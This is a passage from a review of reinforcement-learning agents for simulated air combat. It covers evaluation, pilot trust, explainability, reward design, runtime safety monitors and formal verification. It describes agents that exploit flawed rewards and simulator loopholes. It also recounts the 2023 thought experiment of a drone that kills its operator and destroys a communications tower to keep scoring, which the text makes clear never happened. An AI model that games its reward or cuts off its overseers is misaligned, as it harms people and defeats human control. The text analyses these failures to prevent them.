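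The final evader also did worse against a scripted pursuer than it had at the start of self-play. At that point, after some preliminary training, the pursuer kept it in view 9.5 per cent of the time. This soon fell to about 4 per cent, then rose to 12.3 per cent by the end. The final score of 0.909 may therefore be due as much to a poor evader as to a good pursuer.

Tang and colleagues also compared this method with two others that draw opponents from a store of past policies, one evenly and the other favouring policies that the agent fails against. The simplest method had the best average for both roles, despite its uneven progress. Different evaders did best against different pursuers, which an average can hide. The average also depends on how many opponents of each kind the researchers include. The ranking is tentative because each method had only two training runs.

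### What a common benchmark would need

Air combat researchers can't easily run such a table across laboratories, because an agent built for one simulator doesn't work in another. In a one-against-one fight, Sun and Tan's simulator gives each agent three rows of 40 numbers, BVR Gym gives it a history of 40 rows of 15 numbers, and B-ACE gives it 22 numbers. A benchmark would first have to standardise the observations, the commands, the aircraft and weapon models, the time limit and the definition of a win. It would probably need separate tracks for dogfights and long-range combat. Each pair of agents should also fight twice from every starting position, swapping sides, so that neither gains from a favourable start.

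The AlphaDogfight Trials had much of this, including a shared simulator and an independent organiser. But the organisers gave teams the opposing agents to practise against, so results against those agents partly reflected familiarity. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), which tests game strategies written by language models, makes five opponents available during training and holds back five for the test. An air combat benchmark could do the same if the held-back opponents used different tactics, not just different aircraft. The organiser would have to replace them from time to time, because developers who see their scores after every attempt can gradually fit their agents to opponents they have never seen.

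Entrants would also need to submit several independently trained agents per method, and the organiser could train an exploiter against each agent with the same amount of computing time. Publishing a record of every fight would let others recalculate the results with different rules for draws, or count the crashes, which is no longer possible for Sun and Tan's duels.

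## How pilots judge realism, explanations and trustworthiness

Even a perfectly fair benchmark would measure only how well agents fight, not whether they behave like the pilots they represent, whether people can understand their choices, or whether pilots know when to rely on them and when to take over. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, a script that anyone can read may not fly like a real pilot, and pilots may trust a neural network even though nobody can explain its choices.

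### What pilots want from a training opponent

Swedish researchers interviewed three pilots about training with simulated aircraft and then surveyed 25 pilots. The participants were experienced fighter pilots from the Swedish Air Force and test pilots from Saab. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much various qualities of an agent matter at different stages of training. In basic training, a pilot learns to fly and operate a new type of aircraft. Training in tactical procedures comes next, followed by mission training, in which pilots practise complete missions as a team.

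| Quality of the agent | Basic training | Mission training |
|---|---|---|
| Can repeat a fixed behaviour | Important | Important, but opinions varied more |
| Uses advanced tactics | Modest importance | Very important |
| Challenges the trainee | Low importance | Important |
| Performs realistically, not perfectly | Lower half of the scale | Important |
| Instructors can explain its behaviour afterwards | Very important | Very important |

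Gorton and colleagues summarise the results as a progression in which basic training needs predictable agents, procedure training needs agents that are also tactically advanced, and mission training needs agents that follow an enemy's doctrine as well. The ratings only partly fit this progression, because pilots wanted repeatable behaviour at every stage, even in mission training, where they also wanted surprises. These two wishes are compatible if the instructor can choose between them, for example by repeating a scenario exactly to practise one skill and then varying it so that trainees cannot memorise it.

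The pilots also wanted opponents to make mistakes. Human role-players sometimes make small deliberate errors so that trainees can learn to exploit them. In one example from the study, the pilot of a hostile aircraft notices that a trainee's radar is tracking it and has to decide whether to fly on. A real enemy would consider only the mission, but a role-player also considers what the trainee is supposed to learn. An agent that copied the enemy perfectly would not take the trainee's learning into account.

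Offering instructors many agents could help meet such varied needs. Gorton and colleagues describe a project in which nine companies, funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, are building a library of opponents. Software would recommend an opponent to suit the scenario and the trainee.

The survey shows which qualities pilots want in an agent, but it does not show whether any existing agent has them. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small. Pilots could also rate every quality as important without choosing between them.

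### Comparing an agent with something else

When pilots watch a single agent and call it realistic, their judgement is weak evidence because they have nothing to compare the agent with. Toubman avoided this by having instructors compare the generated scripts with hand-made ones. This baseline is useful because instructors may find hand-made opponents unrealistic too.

If instructors' realism ratings for hand-written and generated opponents do not differ significantly, this does not show that the two kinds are equally realistic, because a study with very few ratings would nearly always find no significant difference. Suppose the hand-written opponents average 3.6 out of 5 and the generated ones 3.3. The difference is −0.3, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.7 to 0.1, so an ordinary test would not find it significant.

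An *equivalence test* checks whether the difference is small enough to ignore. Researchers first set a margin, say 0.5 points either way, and the whole interval has to fit inside it. Here the interval extends to −0.7, so the generated opponents might be noticeably worse. The study has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. The number of instructors matters more than the number of ratings, because 20 ratings from one instructor largely reflect that person's taste.

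Ratings of recorded fights also cannot show whether trainees learn more from some opponents than from others. To find out, researchers would have to train comparable groups against different opponents and then test every group against the same new opponent.

### Connecting people with the Swiss agents

Pilots can learn more about an agent by fighting it than by watching it, and the Swiss group's link to VR-Forces lets them do so. VR-Forces sends each aircraft's position, orientation and velocity over a network, and the trained agents respond in real time. People fly from a purpose-built cockpit with a joystick or similar controls, and several can join the same battle.

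Selmonaj and colleagues have not reported an evaluation with users. Their reported 80 per cent win rate in ten-against-ten fights comes from battles against computer-controlled enemies. They plan to record how people fly with and against the agents, ask pilots for feedback, and use both to make the agents more realistic. They also expect agents to produce new manoeuvres that would be valuable in training, but pilots have not yet confirmed this.

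An evaluation would have to distinguish the agent's faults from those caused by its link to VR-Forces. If VR-Forces calculates the aircraft's movement, pilots might blame the agent's tactics for problems caused by a mismatch between VR-Forces' flight model and the one used in training. Selmonaj and colleagues are developing a way to train agents inside VR-Forces, which would remove this mismatch.

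### Explaining one manoeuvre

The Swedish pilots wanted explanations for the debriefing after a flight, such as why an opponent fired a missile at a certain moment. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the decision. One that sounds right to the listener is *plausible*, but it may not be faithful. Pilots are good judges of plausibility, but they cannot see inside a neural network, so their approval does not show that an explanation is faithful.

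*Reward decomposition* splits an agent's expected reward into parts that a person can name. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions its use in close air combat. Researchers applied it to a dogfighting agent with three rewards, for pointing at the enemy, for being behind it and for keeping a suitable distance. The weights were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The agent learned a separate estimate for each reward and chose the action with the highest total:

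$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here Q_c(s,a) is the future reward of type c that the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. In an invented example, the agent chooses between two turns:

| Action | Pointing | Being behind | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down and turn right | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| Speed up and turn right | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 6.7 |

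The agent slows down because it expects to spend more time behind the enemy that way. Pointing makes up 53 per cent of that action's total value, so a chart of the parts would show it as the main contribution, but it cannot explain the choice because it is worth the same for both actions. Explaining why an agent chose one action over another requires comparing the value of each part across the two actions.

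In the study, the agent once slowed down and turned right when an enemy was in front of it and within range. Its expected reward was higher for pointing at the enemy and for being behind it than for distance. The researchers were surprised that the other actions scored almost as well, because speeding up could have carried the aircraft in front of its enemy. The similar scores may be due to a flaw in the policy, or to each action being so short that the agent loses little from a bad action before it can correct it at the next decision.

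The method was more clearly useful in a pair of mirror-image fights. The target flew straight, and the agent started 1,000 m away, first on one side and then on the other. The agent turned both times, but it closed in only from the first side and stayed far away from the other. After 20 seconds, the estimate for being behind the target favoured slowing down and outweighed the estimate for distance, which favoured speeding up. A good policy should respond to mirror-image situations in mirror-image ways, so the decomposition helped to locate a defect.

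These explanations are faithful in one important respect, because the agent uses the same estimates to choose its actions. The estimates may still be wrong. Researchers could check them by letting the agent fly on from many situations and comparing the estimated reward of each type with the reward received. The study relied on worked examples, which show that a developer can use the method to find faults, but not that a pilot would understand the agent better.

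In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understood an agent, though not in air combat. They combined reward decomposition with a summary of the agent's behaviour at decisive moments. In two user studies, both methods helped participants understand the agent, and reward decomposition was more useful for identifying its priorities.

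The method is hard to use in a dogfight because its estimates can change sharply from one moment to the next. The researchers therefore also averaged the estimates over broad types of position, such as head-on or defensive. In one set of defensive positions, most of the agent's predicted reward came from pointing at the enemy, whereas a pilot might have expected getting behind the enemy to matter more. Averages are easier to read, but they can hide a decision that lost the fight.

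The researchers also simplified the problem to two dimensions and nine actions to make the agent easier to explain. Most of the stronger agents have a separate actor and critic, so splitting up the critic's estimates would show what guided the training, but the actor might not follow those estimates exactly.

### Which inputs mattered

*Feature attribution* gives each input a score for its influence on a decision. A common method uses Shapley values, which *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as an average contribution across different scenarios. Suppose a network's probability of firing a missile depends on the distance to the target and the closing speed. The calculation replaces one or both with typical values and records what happens:

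| Inputs with their real values | Probability of firing |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Distance only | 0.5 |
| Closing speed only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Adding the real distance raises the probability by 0.3 if closing speed is at its typical value and by 0.6 if it is at its real value, so the score for distance is the average, 0.45. The same calculation gives closing speed a score of 0.25, and the two scores add up to the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

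A pilot at a debriefing would learn from these scores that distance mattered most, but not whether the agent would have fired from 5 km further away. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) criticises such scores in general for highlighting parts of a situation without showing how the policy uses them. *MACIE* (2025) adds that they do not answer "what if" questions.

The scores can also mislead because the calculation may combine inputs that never occur together, such as a missile launched 40 km away and a flight time of two seconds. The network has never learned what to do in such a situation, so its output means little. To test the scores, researchers can make realistic changes to the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring inputs. If the scores are faithful, changing the highest-scoring inputs should alter the agent's decisions much more often.

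A *counterfactual* explanation answers a "what if" question by changing one condition and running the policy again. Researchers used pairs of factual and counterfactual scenarios to explain a fighter agent they had trained to decide when to engage. If the agent attacks when it has four missiles and retreats when it has one, the number of missiles affects its decision in that situation. The answer is faithful because it comes from the policy itself, but it may not apply to a different enemy or distance.

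### Simpler copies of a policy

Researchers can also train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the neural network. *MACIE* calls this policy distillation and notes that it gives up some of the network's complexity for transparency. A pilot can follow a small tree's rules from top to bottom, such as "if a missile is close, turn hard; otherwise, if the enemy is in range, fire".

A decision tree can match a network on nearly all decisions and still be a bad explanation of it. Suppose an agent breaks away from missiles in 3 per cent of its decisions. A tree that never breaks away could agree with it 97 per cent of the time, yet would miss every one of those breaks, the decisions that matter most for survival. Researchers should report agreement separately for rare and dangerous situations. They should also test the tree by having it fly the simulated aircraft, because its small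 errors can build up as they do in behaviour cloning.

A larger tree can copy the network more closely, but it soon becomes too big for anyone to follow. Developers can instead train a small tree as the policy itself, which makes the explanation faithful by definition. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* reports that shallow trees are easier to understand than deep networks, but that training them directly tends to be unstable and reduce performance.

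Explaining a team's behaviour is even harder. Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, adapted several explanation methods to air combat and linked the agents' tactics to reasoning that people can follow. These links need testing because the same action can have several plausible explanations. For example, an aircraft that turns away may be drawing an enemy towards its teammate or simply fleeing. Researchers could rerun the fight from the same moment without the teammate. If the aircraft turns away just as often, it was probably not acting as bait.

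### Why more trust is not always better

An explanation or a good record can persuade a pilot to rely on an agent more than it deserves. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, defines the two possible errors with three probabilities. P_auto is the agent's real chance of success, P_man is the pilot's chance when flying by hand, and P_trust is the pilot's estimate of the agent's chance:

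$$\text{overtrust: } P_{\text{trust}} > P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}} \qquad \text{undertrust: } P_{\text{trust}} < P_{\text{man}} < P_{\text{auto}}$$

Han and colleagues' dogfighting agent won about 86 per cent of its fights against its training opponent and 54 per cent against a version of that opponent with fewer rules. Suppose a pilot could beat either opponent 70 per cent of the time but had only seen the agent fight the first. The pilot would expect it to win 86 per cent of the time and would leave it in control against the second opponent, lowering the chance of winning from 70 to 54 per cent. A pilot who had only seen it fight the second opponent would take over against the first, lowering the chance of winning from about 86 to 70 per cent.

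In the first case, a display that increased the pilot's trust would make things worse. As Taylor points out, a system that calibrates trust must sometimes lower the user's trust in it. Other errors do no harm. For example, a pilot who expected the agent to win 95 per cent of the time, when it actually won 86, would still be right to leave it in control.

These definitions leave out the pilot's other work. It may be sensible to let a slightly worse agent fly the dogfight if this frees the pilot to direct other aircraft.

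### How Air Combat Evolution measured trust

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme aimed for that division of work. A pilot who has to watch the agent constantly gains little from it, so the programme studied trust as well as the agents' fighting skill. SoarTech, an American company that develops autonomous systems, took on the trust research with partners including the University of Iowa. In the first phase, the researchers modelled trust from pilots' interactions with the system and from physiological data, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*.

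*Automating Flight Control* describes real flights in an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer, in which a safety pilot carried out the AI's control commands while cockpit sensors recorded the test pilot's physiological responses. DARPA also considered measuring where pilots point their heads and the distance travelled before a person takes over, a measure used for self-driving cars. The safety pilot makes the results harder to interpret, because a calm test pilot may be trusting the person at the controls more than the AI.

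In a related live-flight experiment, nine evaluation pilots took part in nine combat scenarios, supervising an agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight while they worked on a mission-management task. The researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the agent, how they divided their attention between the agent and the task, and their mental workload. They validated these measures against conventional self-reports of trust and concluded that they could track possible signs of trust in real time.

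The researchers had not yet worked out how to tell justified trust from too much or too little. A pilot who rarely looks at the agent may trust it or may just be too busy. A pilot who takes over may distrust the agent or may have spotted a real error. Heart rate is ambiguous too, because hard manoeuvres raise it whatever the pilot thinks of the agent.

In research partly funded by the programme, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between monitoring the agent and other combat tasks (*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*). The agent appeared to control the aircraft during live combat manoeuvres, but did not actually do so. With the system on, pilots performed better overall, their workload fell and their trust rose. The performance gain is a more convincing benefit than the rise in trust, which is good only if pilots trusted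 the agent too little before.

A better test would vary the agent's reliability and check whether pilots' trust changes with it. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a test like this, in which 13 fighter pilots monitored uncrewed aircraft in a cockpit simulator. Four of the six scenarios included an aircraft that made errors. Researchers can look for pilots who keep trusting the faulty aircraft or who stop trusting the reliable ones beside it.

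USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, had 17 military aviators carry out several simulated aviation tasks at once with the help of automation. Their self-reported trust alone was not enough to predict how they used the automation. The tasks did not include air combat, but the result is a good reason to record how pilots use an agent as well as how much they say they trust it.

### Showing pilots when to take over

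Taylor's group built a virtual-reality cockpit with three cues to help pilots judge the agent. The first showed whether the agent classed its position as offensive, neutral or defensive, and which way the fight was going. The second gave the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The third warned of the direction and force of the next hard turn.

In early tests, pilots found the first cue useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. That preference fits a recommendation from earlier research, cited by Taylor, to show a cue only when trust needs correcting. The turn warning was not fully working, and the group expected it to be more useful in real flight, where pilots feel the g-forces.

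The chance of winning was hard to calculate. If the display shows 75 per cent for 100 fights, the agent should win about 75 of them, including against unfamiliar opponents. An agent's own estimate may be too optimistic in situations it has never trained for. Taylor thought the number would probably have to combine the agent's estimate with an independent one based on its record in similar situations.

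Another difficulty was that the agents reassessed the fight several times a second, so the display had to smooth out the changes before a person could read them. Smoothing also delays signs that the fight is turning against the agent, which is a serious drawback if a head-on pass can decide the fight within seconds.

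## Unintended behaviour and methods of limiting it

A pilot may have only seconds to take over from an agent that is flying badly, so designers also try to find and limit bad behaviour before a flight. This is hardest when the agent scores well, because the problem doesn't show in its results.

### How an agent can score well and behave badly

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a survey of many kinds of AI system, distinguishes flawed rewards from flawed simulators. An agent can earn a flawed reward by following the rules without serving their purpose, and the designers then have to rewrite the reward. Even when the reward is reasonable, an agent can exploit a bug or omission in the simulator, which the designers then have to repair. An agent can also fail because it meets a situation unlike any in its training.

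Lockheed Martin's agent in the AlphaDogfight Trials tended to break off its attacks inside 800 feet, and may have had more than one of these problems. Pope and colleagues suspected that it had learned to give up fights it had nearly won because training used tenfold health and gave no reward for finishing off an opponent.

A perfect head-on pass destroys an aircraft with normal health but removes only a tenth of a training aircraft's health. Training fights therefore nearly always had a next pass, which made a good position for it valuable. The reward also ignored how much health the opponent had left, so a hit on an opponent with 5 per cent of its health earned no more than the same hit on an undamaged one, even though it could have ended the fight.

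This explanation is plausible but untested. To separate the two causes, the team would have to train one agent with normal health and another with a bonus for the kill, then compare how often each broke off.

Shaped rewards often encourage unintended behaviour, as DeMay and colleagues warned. Even a penalty can do this if it gives the agent a reason to end the fight. *Light Aircraft Game* (2025), which describes rewards for simulated air combat, gives a penalty of 200 points for crashing. Suppose an agent on the defensive loses 1 point a second, with 250 seconds left. If it expects no improvement and later points count in full, it does better to crash at once and lose 200 points than to fight on and lose 250.

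In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) guarded against this problem by adding 5 points to the reward at every step when they trained agents to balance a pendulum. This made most rewards positive, so agents no longer gained by ending an episode early.

Simulators also have loopholes, such as the height rule that let Han and colleagues' agent get behind its opponent, or the unenforced 500-foot rule in the AlphaDogfight Trials. A crude simulator may let an aircraft keep flying after it hits the ground. Hamilton and colleagues recommend ending the simulation when the aircraft crashes, because otherwise the agent also has to learn what to do afterwards.

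Researchers can test for a suspected loophole by closing it and flying the same policy again. If the win rate falls sharply, the agent probably relied on the loophole, although the change may also have made the task harder.

Some failures appear only in certain kinds of fight. Heron's early agents flew into the floor while defending, and the Swiss group's agents fled from enemies they outnumbered. More training on such fights can help, but only after somebody has noticed the failure.

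### The 2023 story of a drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story of a military agent exploiting its reward describes an experiment that never took place. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's report of the talk described a simulated drone that had to find and destroy missile sites, while a human operator made the final decision on each attack.

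According to that report, the drone earned points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator, who sometimes refused permission to destroy them. After further training took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it.

The story spread widely before the society published a correction on 2 June, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The colonel admitted having misspoken and said the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The colonel added, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", and called the outcome plausible. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* reports that an Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation.

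The story does show how a reward could create a bad incentive. Suppose there are ten sites worth 1 point each, and the operator forbids attacks on three. A drone that obeys earns 7 points. If killing the operator lets it attack all ten, it earns 10. A 5-point penalty for killing the operator reduces that to 5, but the drone can still earn 10 by destroying the tower. A better reward would give points only for approved attacks, so the drone would earn nothing after cutting itself off from the operator.

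But the story involved no simulator, training or results, so it is not evidence that any agent has behaved this way, or of how often one would. For a drone to learn this behaviour, the simulator would have to include the operator and the tower as possible targets and let the drone fire without permission. The drone would also have to try these attacks during training and find that they raised its score. The War Zone asked why designers would only deduct points for attacks on friendly forces when they could block them completely.

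### A minimum-altitude example

The difference between discouraging an action and blocking it is easier to see with a simple limit, such as a minimum altitude. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 300 m, roughly the floor in the AlphaDogfight Trials. It is descending at speed v and needs a time τ to roll its wings level before it can pull up with a net upward acceleration a. It can still stay above the floor if

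$$h - h_{\min} \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where h is its height and h_min is the floor. The first term on the right is the height it loses while rolling, and the second is the height it loses in the pull-up. The table assumes that rolling level takes one second and that a is 30 m/s², roughly a 4 g pull.

| Descent rate | Height lost while rolling | Height lost in the pull-up | Lowest height at which recovery can start |
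|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 50 m | 42 m | 392 m |
| 100 m/s | 100 m | 167 m | 567 m |
| 150 m/s | 150 m | 375 m | 825 m |

A safety method has to act while recovery is still possible, which may be long before the aircraft reaches the limit. For example, an aircraft descending at 150 m/s through 700 m is still 400 m above a 300 m altitude floor, but it will drop to 175 m before it can level out. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* with the example of a car that is two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour and can no longer avoid hitting it.

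### Penalties

The simplest method is to subtract points when the aircraft flies too low. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) describes a dogfighting agent that loses 4 points whenever it leaves its permitted altitude range. The penalty is the same however far the aircraft is outside the range, so it gives the agent no extra reason to keep a violation small.

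*TempFuser* describes a penalty that starts earlier. It applies below 1,000 feet to keep the aircraft above a minimum of 250 feet, and grows steeply with the rate of descent. With the recovery assumed above, however, an aircraft descending faster than about 91 m/s would already be too low to recover at 1,000 feet. The agent would have to pull out before the penalty began, and it would have to learn to do so from earlier failures.

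A penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out. Suppose a dive offers a shot worth 10 points and has a 10 per cent chance of taking the aircraft below the altitude floor. With a penalty of 50, the dive is worth 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5 points on average, so the agent dives. Only a penalty above 100 would stop it. But a penalty of 1,000 would also discourage a dive with a 2 per cent risk, and the agent might stop using height for defence.

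### Constrained learning

In *constrained learning*, designers set an acceptable violation rate instead of guessing the right penalty. The training program looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

where R is the total reward for a fight, C is 1 if the aircraft breaks the floor and 0 otherwise, and d is the permitted rate. A common method adjusts the penalty, λ, as training goes on:

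$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat C - d)\bigr)$$

Here Ĉ is the violation rate in recent fights, and η sets the size of each adjustment. If λ is 50, η is 400, d is 5 per cent and the agent goes below the floor in 10 per cent of fights, each update adds 20 to the penalty. After three updates the penalty is 110, and the dive in the example no longer increases the agent's total reward. If the agent then stops going below the floor, the penalty falls.

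An agent can meet a limit on its average rate of violations and still be dangerous in some situations. If one fight in ten starts at low altitude, and the agent drops below the altitude floor in half of those fights but in no others, it meets the 5 per cent limit exactly. Bagci and colleagues found in strike planning that an unconstrained agent earned the most reward but broke a limit in 44 per cent of test missions. With a method that limited only the average, the agent could still break limits almost four times as often as allowed in one scenario.

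### Forbidden actions

A program can also remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses. For example, if the agent can climb, fly level or dive, the program calculates where each action would take the aircraft and removes any that would make recovery impossible. Hamilton and colleagues call this *preemptive shielding*. It suits agents that choose from a short list of manoeuvres but is harder to apply to agents that move the stick and throttle freely.

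An overly simple rule can prevent the agent from making useful manoeuvres. If the program forbade all dives below 825 m, the aircraft could not dive gently at 600 m, even though it could still recover from 392 m when descending at 50 m/s. A rule that accounts for the descent rate gives the agent more freedom.

### A separate monitor

With a *runtime monitor*, the agent can request any action, but a separate program checks the request before the aircraft carries it out. For the minimum altitude, the monitor could work like this:

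1. It reads the aircraft's height, speed and attitude, and the policy's command.
2. It predicts where the command would take the aircraft by the next check.
3. From that point, it simulates a backup manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up.
4. If the simulated aircraft stays above the floor, the monitor lets the command through.
5. Otherwise, it replaces the command with the backup manoeuvre.
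6. It returns control to the policy once the aircraft is safe again.

Suppose the aircraft is at 840 m, descending at 150 m/s, and the monitor checks ten times a second. If the policy continues the dive, the aircraft will be at 825 m at the next check and can still recover, so the monitor allows it. At 825 m, continuing the dive would take the aircraft to 810 m, which is too low to recover, so the monitor takes over. The aircraft drops to 675 m while it rolls level and reaches its lowest point at exactly 300 m.

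The result depends on how accurate the prediction is. If the real aircraft can manage only 25 m/s² in the pull-up, it needs 450 m instead of 375 m and ends up 75 m below the floor. A designer therefore has to add a margin, which leaves the agent less room to manoeuvre.

F-16s have carried a monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet (about 900 m) above the ground.

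A monitor for a neural network can work in the same way, because it only has to check the network's commands, regardless of how the network chose them. Engineers can also retrain the network without verifying the monitor again. But the monitor enforces only the limits that someone has written down. It would not have stopped Lockheed Martin's agent from giving away a near victory, because that broke no safety limit.

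### A monitor tested on a real F-16

A sudden takeover can disrupt a manoeuvre, so some monitors take control gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe Guardrails, which mixes the pilot's or agent's command u_d with a backup command u_b:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_d + \lambda\,u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,m)}$$

Here m is the safety margin that would remain if the backup manoeuvre began immediately, and β sets how quickly Guardrails takes over. This λ is the backup's share of control, not a penalty. If β is 1, the backup has 5 per cent of control at a margin of 3, half at 0.7 and all at zero.

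In September 2024, the group tested Guardrails on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in 14 trials over five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. In one trial, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. Other trials added a vertical boundary that the aircraft was not allowed to cross. Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary and held it there while the pilot kept trying to roll towards it.

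Singletary and colleagues report success in every trial, but the aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. They had limited the commanded g-force, not the measured g-force, and the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than their model, which treated it as a point and ignored wind.

Guardrails also reduced performance. They began to act well before the aircraft reached the floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards a limit. If they took over more strongly, the aircraft would bob less, but the pilot would have less control. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests, which could be dangerous in a dogfight.

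These tests show that the monitor can restrain a determined human, but an AI agent might push against the limits in other ways. When agents flew the X-62A in dogfights, safety pilots could switch them off but never had to, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

### Avoiding other aircraft

Unlike the ground, another aircraft can turn towards the agent. Many existing mid-air collision avoidance systems warn the pilot and recommend a manoeuvre. Singletary and colleagues left collision avoidance between aircraft for future work.

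In a dogfight, a collision monitor could also prevent an aircraft from making some attacks. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at a combined 1,250 feet per second, and a monitor has to keep them 500 feet apart. If only one of them turns, with a sideways acceleration of 30 m/s², it needs about 3.2 seconds to move 500 feet to the side. It has to start turning when they are about 4,000 feet apart, before the opponent comes within the 3,000-foot range of the AlphaDogfight gun.

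If both aircraft turn, in opposite directions, they can wait to do so until they are about 2,800 feet apart. That leaves only about 0.15 seconds in gun range, and the enemy may not turn. Using a monitor to enforce the pilots' 500-foot rule in this way would practically rule out the head-on attack that won Falco most of its fights.

### Agents that come to depend on the monitor

A monitor that corrects every dangerous command during training may also keep the agent from learning to avoid such commands, because the agent never experiences their consequences. Hamilton and colleagues studied this by training 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. The table shows results for one kind of monitor, averaged over ten PPO agents per row.

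| Docking task | Penalty for triggering the monitor | Success with monitor on, per cent | Success with monitor off, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92 | 34 |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73 | 46 |
| Three dimensions | No | 50 | 44 |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89 | 92 |

In two dimensions, the agents trained without a penalty clearly came to rely on the monitor. A penalty reduced this dependence but also lowered success with the monitor on. In three dimensions, the penalty helped in both tests. Whether an agent became dependent also varied with its random seed, so a single training run could easily be misleading.

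Across the experiments, agents that trained without a monitor but lost points for violations were consistently among the best. This suggests adding the monitor to an air combat agent after it has trained in simulation, where crashes harm nobody and the agent can learn from them. But docking a spacecraft involves no opponent, and nobody knows whether the result would hold in a dogfight.

Hamilton and colleagues also found that other studies often exaggerate the benefits of safe training methods. Some studies gave the safer agents easier starting positions or tuned settings only for those agents. When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for such differences, almost all the improvement disappeared.

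### What formal verification can prove

In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure is one that happens about once in a billion flight hours, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, by the same calculation that gave 59 trials for a 5 per cent limit. *Formal verification* is instead an attempt to prove that a system meets a stated requirement in every case within a defined range.

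For a neural network, the requirement usually links a range of inputs to a range of outputs. Take an invented network with a single neuron that commands a pull-up of

$$u = 4\max(0,\ d - m)$$

measured in g, where d is the descent rate in hundreds of metres per second and m is the height above the floor in kilometres. If d is between 1.0 and 1.2 and m is between 0.2 and 0.3, then d − m must be between 0.7 and 1.0. The network therefore always commands between 2.8 and 4 g. This covers every combination in the range, including those that nobody has tested.

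But the proof doesn't show that the aircraft stays above the floor. When the aircraft is 200 m above the floor at 120 m/s, the network commands 4 g, but with the acceleration assumed earlier, the aircraft needs 240 m to level out. To prove that the aircraft is safe, engineers have to verify the network together with a model of how the aircraft moves.

Larger networks are also much harder to verify. Simple range calculations do not account for how values depend on each other. If two neurons always have the same value, between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but a calculation that treats them separately gives a range from −1 to 1.

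An exact verification method can treat each combination of neurons being on or off as a separate case. Each of Lockheed Martin's low-level policies had 12,288 neurons in its hidden layer, which gives 2¹²²⁸⁸ combinations, a number with 3,700 digits. Verification programs can rule out many combinations without checking them individually, but the task remains very large.

A whole engagement involves thousands of linked decisions. The AlphaDogfight agents could make 15,000 in a five-minute fight. A verifier would have to calculate every command the network might give, every position the aircraft might reach as a result, and then every command from those positions, and allow for anything the opponent might do. If the calculation overestimated the range of possible positions by 1 per cent at each step, the range would be about 145 times too wide after ten seconds (500 steps). It might then include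 a crash that could never happen, so the proof could fail even if the agent was safe.

The proof also has to hold for the computer that flies the aircraft. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic might not cover the rounding differences that sometimes changed the results of Lockheed Martin's fights.

A simple monitor is usually more practical to verify than the network it supervises, but that advantage shrinks if the safety system is itself a neural network. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a system, from a concept project for the Hürjet, a jet trainer made by Turkish Aerospace. Engineers would have to verify the learned recovery, but this should still be easier than verifying dogfighting behaviour, because a recovery lasts only seconds and involves no manoeuvring opponent.

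## What happens when simulation-trained agents fly real aircraft

Win rates, safety monitors and formal proofs all depend on a model of how the aircraft moves, and flying the agent in a real aircraft tests that model. The *simulation-to-reality gap* is any difference between an agent's behaviour in its simulator and in a real aircraft. An official on AFRL's autonomy team called it "critical" to fly agents after training to check how live flight differs from the simulator.

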